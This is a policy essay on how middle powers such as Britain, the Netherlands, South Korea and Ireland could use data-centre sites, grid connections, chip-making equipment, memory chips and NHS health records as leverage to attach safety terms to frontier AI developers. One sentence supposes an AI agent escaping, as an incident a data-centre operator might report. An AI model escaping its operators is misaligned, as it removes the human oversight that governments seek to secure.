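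The steer is better evidence of what ministers want from competition law. They treated lighter enforcement as a way to attract investment, and offered it to every company without asking AI developers for anything in return. In January 2026 the government went further and consulted on making the tests for material influence and share of supply more predictable. Investors would welcome that, but the CMA could review unusual partnerships only because those tests were flexible.

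## Energy, data-centre sites and the obsolescing bargain

AI companies need a lot of land and electricity. Ministers have a good deal of say over who gets them, whereas they cannot tell a competition authority how to decide a case. The five largest cloud and internet companies planned to spend almost $700 billion on AI in 2026, according to IET's *Finite resources could cause a data centre crunch in 2026*, and most of what they buy needs a building and grid power.

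If the theory of the obsolescing bargain holds for data centres, a government should get better terms after construction than before. Scholars of multinational companies have studied this shift in mines and oil fields since the 1970s. Their findings apply only partly to data centres, because the most expensive equipment inside wears out or becomes obsolete within about five years.

### What a host state controls

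A host state decides, directly or through its regulators, who may connect to the grid, what companies may build, how much water they may use for cooling and part of what they pay for electricity. It may also own land suitable for data centres.

In Britain the grid connection is the scarcest of these. *Britain's data centre boom is a queue* (Anthony, GridteamAI, 2026) cites a paper by Ofgem, the energy regulator, showing that the queue for connections grew from 41 to 125 gigawatts (GW) between November 2024 and June 2025. About 315 data-centre projects account for some 73 GW of the queue, while the data centres already connected amount to about 2 GW. Great Britain's electricity use peaked at about 45 GW in 2025, according to *A price for holding power?* by the law firm Forsters. Projects wait up to eight years for a connection, according to Wired-Gov's *Ofgem outlines next steps for demand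 connections reforms* (2026).

Many of these projects will never be built. A place in the queue has been cheap to get and keep, so developers have asked for more than they can use. Ofgem's *Curate* (July 2026) proposed a commitment fee for data centres and milestones they must meet to keep their place. Forsters gives the maximum fee as £712,500 per megawatt, which would be about £214 million for a 300-megawatt site. That is a small part of the total for such a site, which could easily cost £10 billion when full of AI chips.

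Britain is in a weaker position on price. According to British government figures, industrial users there paid about four times as much for electricity in 2023 as American ones and nearly 50% more than French ones. *UK Sovereign AI Push Runs Into Its Own Energy Policy*, published by Compare the Cloud, notes that data centres do not qualify for the government's main scheme to offset these costs for industry. France has nuclear power to spare, with net electricity exports of 89 terawatt-hours in 2024, equal to about 10 GW running all year. Norway, Sweden and Quebec have cheap hydropower. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, finds that limits on land, power and grid capacity are already pushing European data centres towards the Nordic countries and Iberia.

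But Sweden, Norway and Finland offer similar things and compete for the same companies, so cheap power gives each of them little leverage.

### Vernon's obsolescing bargain

The economist Raymond Vernon described the obsolescing bargain in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), which presented the main results of a Harvard project on multinational companies. Eden, who taught with Vernon, summarises his starting point in *The realist adjusts the sails* (2000): a multinational pursues profit around the world, while a state pursues many goals inside its own borders, so the two are bound to clash.

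Before a mining company invests, it can choose among several countries and has skills the host lacks, so the host offers generous terms. Once the company has sunk its money into the mine, it cannot move. The mine may also turn out to be far more profitable than anyone expected, and local people learn how to run it. The government then raises taxes, adds conditions or takes the mine over. In Eden's account of Vernon's last book, host governments begin to ask what the company has done for them lately.

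Governments nationalised many foreign mines and oil operations in the early 1970s, which seemed to confirm the theory. But companies differed in how well they protected themselves. Eden, Lenway and Schuler (2004), in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*, recount a study of Chile's 1971 nationalisation of its copper mines. The American company Kennecott, which had built alliances in Chile and abroad, got nearly full compensation, while Anaconda, which had no allies in Chile, got nothing.

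### What happened in manufacturing

Factories turned out differently from mines. In *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, Kobrin (1987) studied 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 countries. He measured bargaining outcomes mainly by the share of the subsidiary the parent company still owned, since many host governments wanted local shareholders.

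Bargaining power did explain the results, but it did not automatically shift towards the host. Kobrin concluded that it may do so where the technology is mature and the factory has few links to the company's operations elsewhere. Where technology keeps changing and production spans many countries, the shift is very slow, and the company may even gain power over time. A government that seizes such a factory gets the existing product but no access to later ones. Oil companies similarly recovered some of their power when drilling in deep water required new technology.

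Kobrin studied developing countries in the 1980s, and a share of ownership is a rough proxy for whatever else a government might want. Still, frontier AI is close to an extreme case of changing technology and global integration, so his results suggest that a British minister should not count on getting better terms by waiting.

A study of Mexico's car industry, which Eden and colleagues also discuss, supports the same conclusion. The Mexican government had the most bargaining power when foreign carmakers wanted to enter its market. The carmakers gained power after they had built relationships with local suppliers and dealers, because the country then depended on them. A data centre's operator could gain power in the same way if hospitals and ministries came to rely on the centre.

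Eden and colleagues proposed a broader "political bargaining model" to replace Vernon's, which assumed that the main negotiation happens at entry and that its terms then decay. In their model, companies and governments negotiate repeatedly over any policy that affects the industry, often with other companies and governments involved, and Vernon's example of a mine is a rare special case. The result depends on each side's goals, on what it has that the other wants, and on constraints such as treaties, domestic politics and earlier contracts.

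The model describes AI better than Vernon's theory does, since a developer that discusses a data centre with a government will probably bring up copyright or safety law at the same time. But it is so flexible that almost any outcome would fit it, whereas Vernon's theory makes a prediction that can be proved wrong.

### A £10 billion site

An invented example shows how much the short life of chips matters. A company spends £10 billion on a data centre. Of this, £6 billion goes on chips, which it writes off evenly over 5 years, and £4 billion on buildings and grid works, which it writes off over 20. If the company leaves, it can sell the chips for half their remaining book value, but it gets nothing for the rest. After *t* years, up to year 5, it would lose this much by leaving, in billions of pounds:

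*loss = ½ × 6 × (1 − t/5) + 4 × (1 − t/20)*

| When the company leaves | Loss on chips (£bn) | Loss on buildings and grid works (£bn) | Total (£bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after it has built and equipped the site | 3.0 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| Year 3 | 1.2 | 3.4 | 4.6 |
| Year 5, before it replaces the chips | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Year 5, after it spends £6 billion on new chips | 3.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 |

Before the company invests, it would lose nothing by going elsewhere. Its loss from leaving, and with it the host's power, jumps when it invests and then falls by £800 million a year. In year 5, the host needs the company to spend another £6 billion and has to court it almost as it did at the start, although the company would still lose £3 billion by moving.

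If the site is worth £200 million more to the company than the next-best one before construction, and the government would be £1 billion worse off without the investment, the formula from Nash's solution gives a government subsidy of £400 million. If the company's departure would still cost the government £1 billion after construction, and the company's advantage from staying equals the loss in the table, the company would instead concede £3 billion just after building, £1.8 billion in year 3 and £1 billion in year 5.

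These amounts depend heavily on the price of used chips. If the company could sell its chips at full book value, as it might in a shortage, it would lose only £4 billion by leaving at the start. Export limits that kept it from selling or moving them abroad would increase the loss. The example also leaves out the revenue the company would lose while it looked for another grid connection. If it had no spare capacity in other countries, that lost revenue could exceed all the other losses combined.

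If a sensible company expects the government to demand £3 billion once the data centre is built, it will either build elsewhere or insist on a contract that rules out new conditions. A government would do better to state its safety terms at the start and agree to review them when the company replaces its chips. The company could then plan for the review, and the government would again have something to offer, such as an extended grid connection or a renewed discount on power.

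### Tenants, treaties and computing that can move

The example assumes that the developer owns the site, which is often untrue. OpenAI relies on Oracle for much of its computing, and Anthropic is building $50 billion of American data centres through Fluidstack, according to the property consultancy Knight Frank. If a developer rents, the landlord and its lenders bear the loss when the developer leaves. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung notes that most of Europe's new AI cloud companies, unlike the large American ones, rely on secured debt, so they would struggle to survive if a data centre stood empty.

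However, whether a developer owns its data centre matters less than what its lease commits it to. A developer that has promised to pay rent for fifteen years is about as tied to the site as an owner, at least until it finds someone to take over the contract. The government can also bind the tenant through the landlord. For example, it could grant a data-centre company a power connection on condition that any frontier developer renting space there reports serious incidents. The landlord would dislike this condition because it would make the space harder to let, but adding the clause would not be technically difficult.

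A second difficulty concerns what a government may change after a company has invested. Treaties leave large gaps in the protection of American AI companies in the main middle powers, although Eden and colleagues argue that a growing network of treaties protects multinationals from host governments. The United States has no investment treaty with Britain, France or Ireland that would let a company take the government to international arbitration, and the trade agreement that replaced NAFTA ended that right between the United States and Canada. A company could still invest through a subsidiary in a third country that has such a treaty, or sue for breach of contract in the local courts.

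Reputation is probably a stronger deterrent than treaties. A government that wants more data centres will hesitate to mistreat the companies that have already built them there. When Canada tried to take more control of its oil industry in the 1980s through the National Energy Program, foreign oil companies moved their rigs out of the country, cancelled investments and got Washington to intervene, and the programme failed.

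Developers can also move computing work abroad while the data centre stays where it is. They use data centres to train models and to run finished models for users, which is called inference. *Data centres and AI compute infrastructure insights 2026*, by the law firm Clifford Chance, warns that training sites in particular could go to countries with lighter rules, because their location hardly matters. Inference is a little more tied to place, since some users want a fast response and some hospitals and banks must keep their data in the country. But a large company can send most requests to another country within seconds.

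A company that abandons a site in Britain can move the work to another country only if it has idle chips there. When computing is scarce, it has to turn some customers away. Losing Britain's share of computing power would not matter to companies for long, though. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty, Security, Scale* estimated in 2025 that the country had about 3% of the world's total, much of it unsuited to AI.

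### Britain's Growth Zones and Stargate UK

The British government has mostly used its sites to attract companies. Its November 2025 plan, *Delivering AI Growth Zones*, offers faster planning decisions, quicker access to power and lower running costs in chosen areas. The electricity discount in Scotland is up to £24 per megawatt-hour. At the maximum discount, a 100-megawatt data centre running at full load would save about £21 million a year. Because the company receives the discount year by year, the government could in principle make it conditional on continued good behaviour, which it cannot do with planning permission once the data centre is built.

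OpenAI announced Stargate UK in September 2025 with the chipmaker Nvidia and the British data-centre company Nscale. They planned to install 8,000 AI chips in north-east England and perhaps 31,000 later, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026). OpenAI paused the project on 9 April 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) quotes the company as saying it would go ahead when "the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed, and notes that OpenAI was also cutting its spending plans before a stock-market listing.

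The regulation was mainly copyright law, then in dispute in Britain. So OpenAI was using a data centre it had not yet built to press for rules it preferred. This fits the political bargaining model, with the company in the stronger position. It is hard to say how much the pressure mattered to OpenAI, because it also had financial reasons to wait.

The government had little leverage over OpenAI. Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK* describes the project as resting on a memorandum of understanding, and OpenAI had sunk little into it. *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds* (Stan, 2026) reports a Guardian investigation which found that apparently nobody from the company had visited a key site before the announcement. In Vernon's terms, the investment never reached the point at which the bargain could start to shift in the government's favour.

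A different project, at Loughton in Essex, failed for lack of power. Nscale was to build a data centre there for £2 billion (The Next Web, cited in Slashdot, *Planned UK Data Center Delayed Until 2030s Over Power Grid Delays*, 2026), with Microsoft as the main tenant. The site was supposed to hold Britain's largest AI supercomputer, but it may not get enough electricity until the 2030s (Euronews, *UK's biggest AI supercomputer may have to wait until 2030s*, 2026). In October 2026 Microsoft withdrew. It was the only publicly announced customer (Collins, *Microsoft ditches residency plans at UK's largest data center*, 2026). Microsoft could leave because it was a tenant, and Nscale was left with the site. The government could not use a grid connection as leverage because it was unable to supply one.

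Later that month the government made a more explicit offer. Under HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026), "strategic" data centres can get extra help if they meet five tests: covering their energy costs, investing in the local community, meeting environmental standards, creating jobs and strengthening national security. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Data Centre Covenant Sets Five Tests for Data Centres* (2026), ministers can reserve grid connections for these data centres, pass on capacity that other projects give up, help them take over existing connection contracts and, in exceptional cases, let them generate their own power until the grid is ready. A new group of ministers, chaired by the Minister for AI, will run the scheme.

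This partly solves the problem of control, because the minister responsible for AI now has some control over the most valuable asset, a grid connection before 2030. Until now the grid operator managed the queue, Ofgem set the rules and local councils decided on most buildings. The government also moved in October 2025 to let data-centre developers ask for a national planning decision instead of a local one, according to the trade body techUK's *Government Statement published on Recognising Data Centres as Nationally Significant Infrastructure*.

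But the government has weakened its position by saying how much it needs the data centres. The Treasury estimates that protecting the national interest will take 6 GW of AI capacity by 2030, about three times the capacity of all the data centres connected today. In November the growth minister called data centres "essential infrastructure" and ruled out slowing their construction (Chen, 2026, *UK has no plans to slow down AI data center construction*). A company that hears this will not expect ministers to turn it away over a disputed condition. Kat Jones, a Scottish campaigner, complains that Britain is "rolling out the red carpet" while other countries tighten their rules (Alexander, 2026, *'Completely lacking in teeth'*).

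The security test could further weaken the government's bargaining position. Strategic data centres are to provide secure computing for the National Health Service and other public bodies. That helps the health service, but each hospital that moves its work there makes the government more dependent on the company, just as Mexico came to depend on its carmakers.

### States that set harder conditions

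Ireland has gone furthest in making data centres offset their effect on the grid. They used around 15% of the country's electricity in 2021 and 23% in 2025, according to Alexander. The grid operator stopped offering new connections around Dublin, and in December 2025 the energy regulator set the conditions for allowing more. A new data centre must have generators or batteries that can match its demand, and after a few years it must cover 80% of its yearly use with additional renewable power generated in Ireland.

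Meeting these demands costs companies much more than filing an incident report. Ireland could make them because many American technology companies already had offices, staff and data centres there, and because it was prepared to do without new ones for several years. It did not get everything it wanted, as some companies responded to the halt by planning gas-burning sites that need no grid connection. The regulator is now considering cheaper gas contracts for data centres that agree to interruptions, but opponents expect these data centres to burn diesel whenever the gas stops.

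Denmark published an emergency law in August 2026 that puts data centres at the back of the grid connection queue. In Canada, the provinces decide which projects get power. Quebec changed its law in 2023 so that its public utility no longer has to supply large new users on request, and a minister chooses among projects of 5 megawatts or more based on their economic, social and environmental benefits. British Columbia makes AI companies compete for a fixed amount of power. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019, then held a competition and in 2023 awarded about 80 megawatts to four bidders, including Microsoft, that promised high energy efficiency and economic benefits.

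Quebec and Singapore have leverage that Britain lacks. Both have less electricity to allocate than companies want, so they choose among applicants, and a minister loses little by refusing one because another is waiting. Britain has a 73 GW queue of projects and could do the same if it removed the speculative ones and stopped treating every data centre as essential.

France took the opposite course. In February 2025 President Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI, most of it for data centres, including €30 to €50 billion from the United Arab Emirates and €20 billion from the Canadian investor Brookfield. The state-owned power company EDF offered land with grid connections already in place. The announcements included no testing or reporting duties for the models that would run in the data centres. Many of the investors were funds and property companies, which could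 not have made commitments about the models.

### Whether any condition concerned model safety

In all these cases, the conditions covered energy, jobs, local spending, the environment or the security of the building. Companies accept such conditions fairly readily. In January 2026, for example, OpenAI promised to pay for the energy infrastructure its Stargate sites need, to calm fears about household bills, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says It Will Pay for Energy Upgrades at Stargate Sites* (2026). Local voters notice their bills, but they don't hold planning committees accountable for untested models.

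The British security test comes closest. Data centres are to work with the National Cyber Security Centre and share relevant information with the government. Ministers could read "relevant information" broadly enough to include thefts of model weights or an agent's escape, but the text, as Bot Mutiny summarises it, contains no duty to test models or report what they do. The only stated penalty for a company that fails a test is losing the government's help.

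The best precedent for attaching a real safety condition to a data-centre site comes from the United States. In January 2025, in his last week in office, President Biden ordered agencies to lease federal land for AI data centres. Developers would have had to meet strict security standards and evaluate the national security implications of the models they built there. President Trump revoked the order in July, before anyone had built under it, so nobody knows whether companies would have accepted the terms.

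Biden's order relied on the government's position as a landlord, and middle powers own land too. The first British Growth Zone is at Culham in Oxfordshire, on the site of a public nuclear research body, and the French state owns EDF and, through it, EDF's land. A landlord can put many conditions in a lease that a planning officer could not put in a permit. Ministers can probably attach conditions just as freely to the extra help under the British covenant, because no company has a right to it, though they would be wise to write the safety purpose into the statute.

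Some safety terms are easier to attach to a data-centre site than others. A host government can send inspectors to check how the operator guards the model weights stored there, though this protects only that copy. It can also measure the site's power use and count its chips, which would help to verify a limit on training if governments ever agreed on one. A right to delay a model's release is not closely tied to any particular site, and a developer would rather rent elsewhere than grant it.

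The British government can still ask for the less demanding terms. It has not yet defined which data centres are strategic, and it has said that they will have to meet additional criteria. It could require frontier developers renting space in them to send the AI Security Institute copies of their EU incident reports. A developer would be very unlikely to give up a pre-2030 grid connection to avoid that.

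## Chip-making equipment and memory chips

A developer that dislikes the terms for building a data centre in Britain can rent space in Norway, but data centres in both countries use chips from the same few factories. Those factories depend on machines, materials and memory from a handful of companies in the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. These supplies would be harder for a developer to replace than anything else middle powers hold. But the companies sell to the whole industry, and the US government strongly influences where their products go.

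### How ASML's machines print chips

The Dutch company ASML makes lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. According to Dylan's *Challenges to Chokepoints*, a study based on interviews with former American and Dutch officials, the machine projects light from a patterned mask onto a wafer coated with photoresist. This chemical hardens or softens where the light hits it. The chipmaker washes away the soft parts, etches the uncovered areas of the wafer, removes the remaining photoresist and repeats the process for the next layer.

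Shorter wavelengths of light print finer patterns. ASML's deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines use a wavelength of 193 nanometres, and its extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nanometres. Chipmakers can get fairly fine patterns from older machines by exposing a layer several times, but this takes longer, costs more and causes more defects, according to ORF America's *Beyond ASML*.

ASML makes all of the world's EUV machines, about 70 a year, and its only competitor in DUV immersion is Nikon of Japan. A laser produces EUV light by hitting tiny droplets of tin, 60,000 times a second in the newest models, according to ASML's *Our business strategy*. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine guides it through a vacuum with mirrors made of more than 100 layers. Only the German company Zeiss makes these mirrors, and Trumpf, also German, makes the laser.

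There is no reliable estimate of how long a rival would need to catch up. Research consortia in America and Europe were working on EUV by the late 1990s, and chipmakers began using it in mass production around 2019. A newcomer would already know that the method works, so ten years seems a reasonable guess for a Western competitor. Canon has long invested in a different method that stamps patterns onto the wafer, but the stamps wear out too fast. Chinese engineers reportedly had an EUV prototype in 2025 and hoped to make working chips with it between 2028 and 2030. An American developer could hardly count on buying those chips, however.

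ASML cannot keep up with demand. It planned to raise capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly by another 30% in 2028 (Gore-Langton, *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*, 2026), but it still expects to fall short of demand in both years (Euronews, *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up*, 2026).

### Japanese materials and South Korean memory

Japanese companies make most of the world's photoresist, and Tokyo Electron supplies nearly all the machines that coat wafers with it for EUV production. Japan used its position in chip materials against South Korea in July 2019, when it began requiring individual export licences for hydrogen fluoride and other chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed. *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Japanese suppliers legally avoided the rule by moving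 production to their subsidiaries in South Korea.

South Korea's strength is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked DRAM, the ordinary working memory in phones and computers. An AI chip wastes time whenever it waits for data, so designers place these stacks right beside the processor. The table combines HBM shares from EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) with DRAM shares from a Korean news report, 박's *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (2026).

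| Company | Home country | Share of HBM revenue, second quarter of 2026 | Share of all DRAM revenue, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | South Korea | 50% | 28.7% |
| Samsung | South Korea | 33% | 37.8% |
| Micron | United States | 18% | 20.6% |

The HBM shares add up to 101% because of rounding. Samsung may since have overtaken SK hynix. 권 (2026) reports in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* that the research firm Bernstein used export statistics to estimate third-quarter HBM revenue at $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK hynix. Whichever company leads, most of the supply is South Korean. Micron gives American buyers an alternative, but it would need years to build enough factories to replace the other two.

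### From an equipment maker to a developer

The Dutch company ASML sells its machines to chipmakers such as TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry that manufactures other companies' designs. Nvidia designs an AI chip, and TSMC makes it. The finished product includes high-bandwidth memory (HBM), usually from South Korea. A cloud company such as Microsoft or Oracle buys the chips and rents them to OpenAI. Dutch pressure on OpenAI would therefore have to pass through a foundry, a chip designer and a cloud company. Google is closer to the foundry because it designs its own AI chips and owns data centres.

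Withholding chip-making equipment would put pressure on AI developers slowly, because chipmakers could keep using the machines they already have. Suppose chipmakers own 300 EUV machines and normally add 70 a year. If the Netherlands stopped all deliveries for a year, capacity at the end of that year would be 19% lower than planned. Chipmakers also need months to install a machine and months more to turn a wafer into finished chips, so a developer might notice nothing for a year. The chips it already used would keep working.

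A ban on servicing would have an effect sooner. ASML's engineers work alongside the machines in customers' factories, and some repairs require skills learned only on the job. Servicing and upgrades brought in €3.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than a quarter of ASML's sales, according to *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-owned *Global Times*.

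But a government cannot use either measure against a frontier developer alone. TSMC's factories also make chips for phones and ordinary computers, and memory makers use EUV machines too. A cut would hurt European manufacturers and Mistral, in which ASML has invested.

Restricting high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would target AI more precisely than restricting chip-making equipment, because nearly all HBM goes into AI chips. HBM makers are also closer to AI developers in the supply chain. They sell directly to chip designers, and in October 2025 OpenAI signed letters of intent with Samsung and SK hynix for the two companies to supply its Stargate data centres.

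### The memory shortage of 2026

The memory market gives some idea of what a restriction would do. DRAM revenue rose 24.5% in a single quarter, to $192.6 billion, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce reported by 박. North American cloud companies had just negotiated multi-year supply contracts, and then ordered still more server memory. TrendForce expected contract prices for DRAM, including HBM, to rise another 15% to 20% in the fourth quarter. SK hynix's operating margin reached 80% (Hsiao, 2026, *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted*).

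Buyers who accept such prices have no good alternative. However, the cloud companies kept buying, while makers of phones and computers struggled to absorb the increases. If a government restricted supply to put pressure on AI developers, other customers would probably struggle in the same way, since the developers and their cloud partners can outbid most of them. The largest developers might even gain if smaller rivals could no longer afford chips.

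Long contracts also affect when a government can bargain. SK hynix has agreements with 14 major customers. South Korea would do best to attach a condition before its companies sign such agreements, because acting later would mean making them break those agreements.

### How the Dutch and Japanese controls on China came about

The history of export controls on China shows how much control the Dutch and Japanese governments have over their chip industries. The Netherlands began keeping EUV machines out of China in 2019. In October 2022, the United States restricted sales of its own chip-making equipment to China and urged its allies to do the same. President Biden raised DUV machines with the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, in January 2023, and officials reached an unpublished deal that month. Japan's controls on 23 types of equipment took effect in July, and Dutch controls took effect in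 September.

The Dutch rules covered machines that can align one circuit layer over another to within 1.5 nanometres. In October 2023, the United States claimed authority over less precise Dutch machines, with alignment errors of up to 2.4 nanometres, if they contained any American parts and were going to advanced Chinese factories. The Netherlands adopted the same limit in September 2024.

Some evidence suggests that the Dutch had influence. American officials called their own October 2022 restrictions a "down payment" to win allies over. After the deal, Dutch licences still let ASML ship DUV machines until January 2024, and China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023. But Dylan found that the two governments had agreed the timetable in advance, and that the Dutch revoked licences after Washington complained about the volume. The former American officials he interviewed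 mostly attributed their restraint to Biden's commitment to alliances, and none mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation. The sequence of events supports their account, though former officials may overstate how much control they had.

The United States has power over ASML partly because ASML makes its EUV machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy, and its subsidiary Cymer builds their light source in San Diego. Washington can also use the foreign direct product rule, which extends American export controls to foreign goods made with American technology. In December 2024, it widened the rule to foreign chip-making equipment containing any chip made with American tools. CSIS says effectively every chip on earth is made with such tools. At the same time, Washington applied its export controls to South Korean HBM bound for China.

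The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would go further by giving allies 150 days to match American controls or face penalties on their companies, according to *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026). *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026) reports that the bill would also stop ASML from servicing machines it has already sold to Chinese customers. Congress hopes to pass the bill as part of the annual defence bill before the end of 2026.

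The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, has promised to resist the bill even if it passes. He is working with the European Commission, Germany and France, and has raised the possibility of countermeasures. But in June 2026 he signed the Netherlands up to Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chips and AI, during a trip to lobby against the bill, according to Gore-Langton (2026), in *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*.

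Bond University has published the opposing view, that the Netherlands could gain leverage over Washington by threatening to relax its export controls on China. This threat is more credible than one to halt deliveries to America's suppliers, because ASML would earn money if the Netherlands carried it out. However, Tom's Hardware notes that under the bill, companies that disobey could lose access to American components, software or customers. Relaxing controls would also help Chinese developers train stronger models, which seems counterproductive if the goal is AI safety.

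### What withholding would cost

ASML expected sales of €43 to €45 billion in 2026, and in 2024 it spent €16 billion on suppliers, mostly in the Netherlands and the rest of the EU. JPMorgan estimates that the MATCH Act would reduce ASML's 2028 revenue by 10%, according to 葉. A government fighting to protect ASML's sales to China, which are a fifth of its total, is unlikely to risk the rest to obtain a safety term from AI developers.

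American retaliation makes the position worse. Suppose buyers of EUV machines would lose 400 if the Netherlands withheld a year's supply, and the Dutch would lose 50. The formula from Nash's solution gives a concession by the buyers of:

*½ × (400 − 50) = 175*

If Washington could impose penalties that cost the Netherlands another 450, at little cost to itself, the result would be:

*½ × (400 − 500) = −50*

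The Dutch would then be the ones to concede. Dylan concludes that a middle power must be able to withstand such escalation long enough to matter. One of his interviewees found it hard to imagine the Dutch winning a cycle of retaliation. The EU as a whole could hold out longer, especially if Germany also controlled exports of Zeiss mirrors and Trumpf lasers.

Threats could also weaken the leverage that ASML provides over time. Its machines last for many years and always need parts, so a government can bargain over them repeatedly. But ASML's chief executive already warns that American restrictions will speed up Chinese development of rival machines. The company could also move some of its work abroad. In 2024 the Dutch government put together a €2.5 billion package for the region around ASML's headquarters to persuade the company to keep growing there.

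### Whether export law allows safety terms

Article 9 of the EU's export control regulation lets member states restrict goods outside the common lists for reasons of public security or human rights. The Netherlands used it for its 2023 controls, and Japan relied on a foreign trade law from 1949. A Dutch minister could argue that AI models able to help terrorists threaten public security. It would be harder to argue that a lithography machine for TSMC threatens public security because an American company might one day use the resulting chips to train an unsafe model.

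CSIS also found that American allies have nothing like the foreign direct product rule. They can block the export of a machine, but have no comparable power over the chips that a customer makes with it. Their powers to restrict particular customers or uses mostly cover weapons of mass destruction and military applications. New legislation could fill the gap, though it would take time and Washington would probably oppose it.

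### Proposals to use the supply chain for safety

No government has made the supply of chip-making equipment or memory conditional on how a frontier developer tests or secures its models. Most published proposals have other aims. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, wants the EU to protect ASML, Zeiss and the Belgian research centre imec to secure Europe's access to chips. The Bennett School of Public Policy at Cambridge (2026) describes ASML's machines as a possible "weapon" for cutting a country off from advanced AI chips.

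Some AI safety advocates have suggested that the EU should let ASML service only foundries that meet safety conditions. The foundries would sell AI chips only to companies that accepted the conditions, and those companies would impose them on developers. But a foundry such as TSMC has no way of knowing whether OpenAI has tested a model properly. If OpenAI broke the rules, the only sanction would be to stop servicing a foundry on which much of the world economy depends, and nobody would expect the EU to do that. Moving the foundry down ASML's order queue would also punish it for something a developer did, but the threat would be more believable, since customers are eager to place orders as far ahead as 2030 (Shilov, 2026, *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity*).

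Chip tracking is more practical. A chip could hold a secret key and use it to answer signals from a server at a known location. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond through optical fibre, so a reply within 10 milliseconds would show that the chip was within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. South Korea could require its memory makers to sell HBM only for chips with this feature. This would help catch smugglers and verify any agreed limit on training.

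Tracking shows where a chip is, but not what its owner does with it, so it cannot replace tests or incident reports. A smuggler might extract the key. Buyers may fear that the same feature could let a foreign government switch their chips off. Only new chips would have the feature, so tracking would take years to cover most of the world's computing power.

The United States has its own reason to want chips tracked, which is to keep advanced ones away from Chinese buyers, so middle powers could propose tracking through Pax Silica without a confrontation. For terms that the United States opposes, such as a right to delay an American model, they would have to use the chip supply against American wishes. The Dutch government has not managed to do that even to protect its country's largest company.

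## Health records and other public data

Refusing a company access to health records hurts only that company and the patients its products might have helped, unlike halting exports of chip-making machines. The best-known records belong to Britain's tax-funded National Health Service (NHS), which treats almost everyone in the country. These records may be essential to firms that build medical AI. The main weakness of health data as leverage over frontier AI is that developers of general-purpose models can do without it.

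### What NHS records can be used for

Researchers value NHS records because the records cover the same people for decades. Much American research relies on insurance claims, which often break off when a patient changes insurer. In Britain, one public service pays for most care and each patient keeps the same NHS number for life, so a researcher can connect a childhood illness with a heart attack fifty years later. The records also include both rich and poor people, whether healthy or sick. According to ABPI's *Pharmaceutical industry priorities for the Health Data Research Service* (2026), a report from the drug companies' trade body, the records of general practitioners (GPs, or family doctors) capture about 90% of a patient's dealings with the NHS.

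In practice, hospitals, GP practices and disease registries hold separate pieces of the data. The ABPI complains that NHS bodies had a contract to link GP records to hospital records for a database that drug companies rely on, but lacked the capacity to do it for more than three years.

A company can train a model on health records to predict a patient's next diagnosis, much as a chatbot predicts the next word. It can also use the records to test a model it built elsewhere. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) drew on the records of 2.1 million adults in north-west England and evaluated a language model's medication reviews for 277 of them. The model flagged every patient who had a problem, but it identified all the problems and the right remedies for only 47% of patients. Developers would struggle to find such failures with exam-style medical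 tests.

The records would add little to the training data for a general-purpose model. The adults in that study had about 1,010 coded events each, such as diagnoses or prescriptions. At that rate, 57 million people, roughly the population of England, would have about 58 billion events. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (2025) used about 1.3 tokens (the units a model reads) per event, which would come to about 76 billion tokens for England. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens of text, so the English records would have added about 0.2%. This estimate leaves out doctors' notes and scans, and rare medical data may be worth more per token than web pages. Still, developers have built models that do well on medical questions without any of this data.

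Medical AI firms have alternatives too. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* used records of 118 million American patients from Epic Cosmos, which the software company Epic compiles from health systems that use its products. That is twice the number of patients in England. However, Epic decides who may use Epic Cosmos, and American records tend to have more gaps.

The difference between the two types of company may narrow. OpenAI and Anthropic both launched health products in January 2026, and evidence that a model works on real NHS patients would help them sell to hospitals. But they would want that evidence mainly for their medical business, which is a small part of what they do.

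### EY's estimate of £9.6 billion a year

Politicians and journalists often quote a 2019 estimate by the consultancy EY that NHS data could be worth £9.6 billion a year. EY's *Realising the value of health care data* reached this figure by adding up the benefits expected if the NHS joined its records into one history per patient and made full use of them.

| Source of the benefit | NHS savings (£bn a year) | Benefit to patients (£bn a year) | When benefits begin |
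|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale data analysis | 2.7 | No estimate | Year 1 |
| AI | 1.7 | 2.5 | Year 3 |
| Medicine tailored to the patient | 0.6 | 2.1 | Year 10 |
| Total | 5.0 | 4.6 | |

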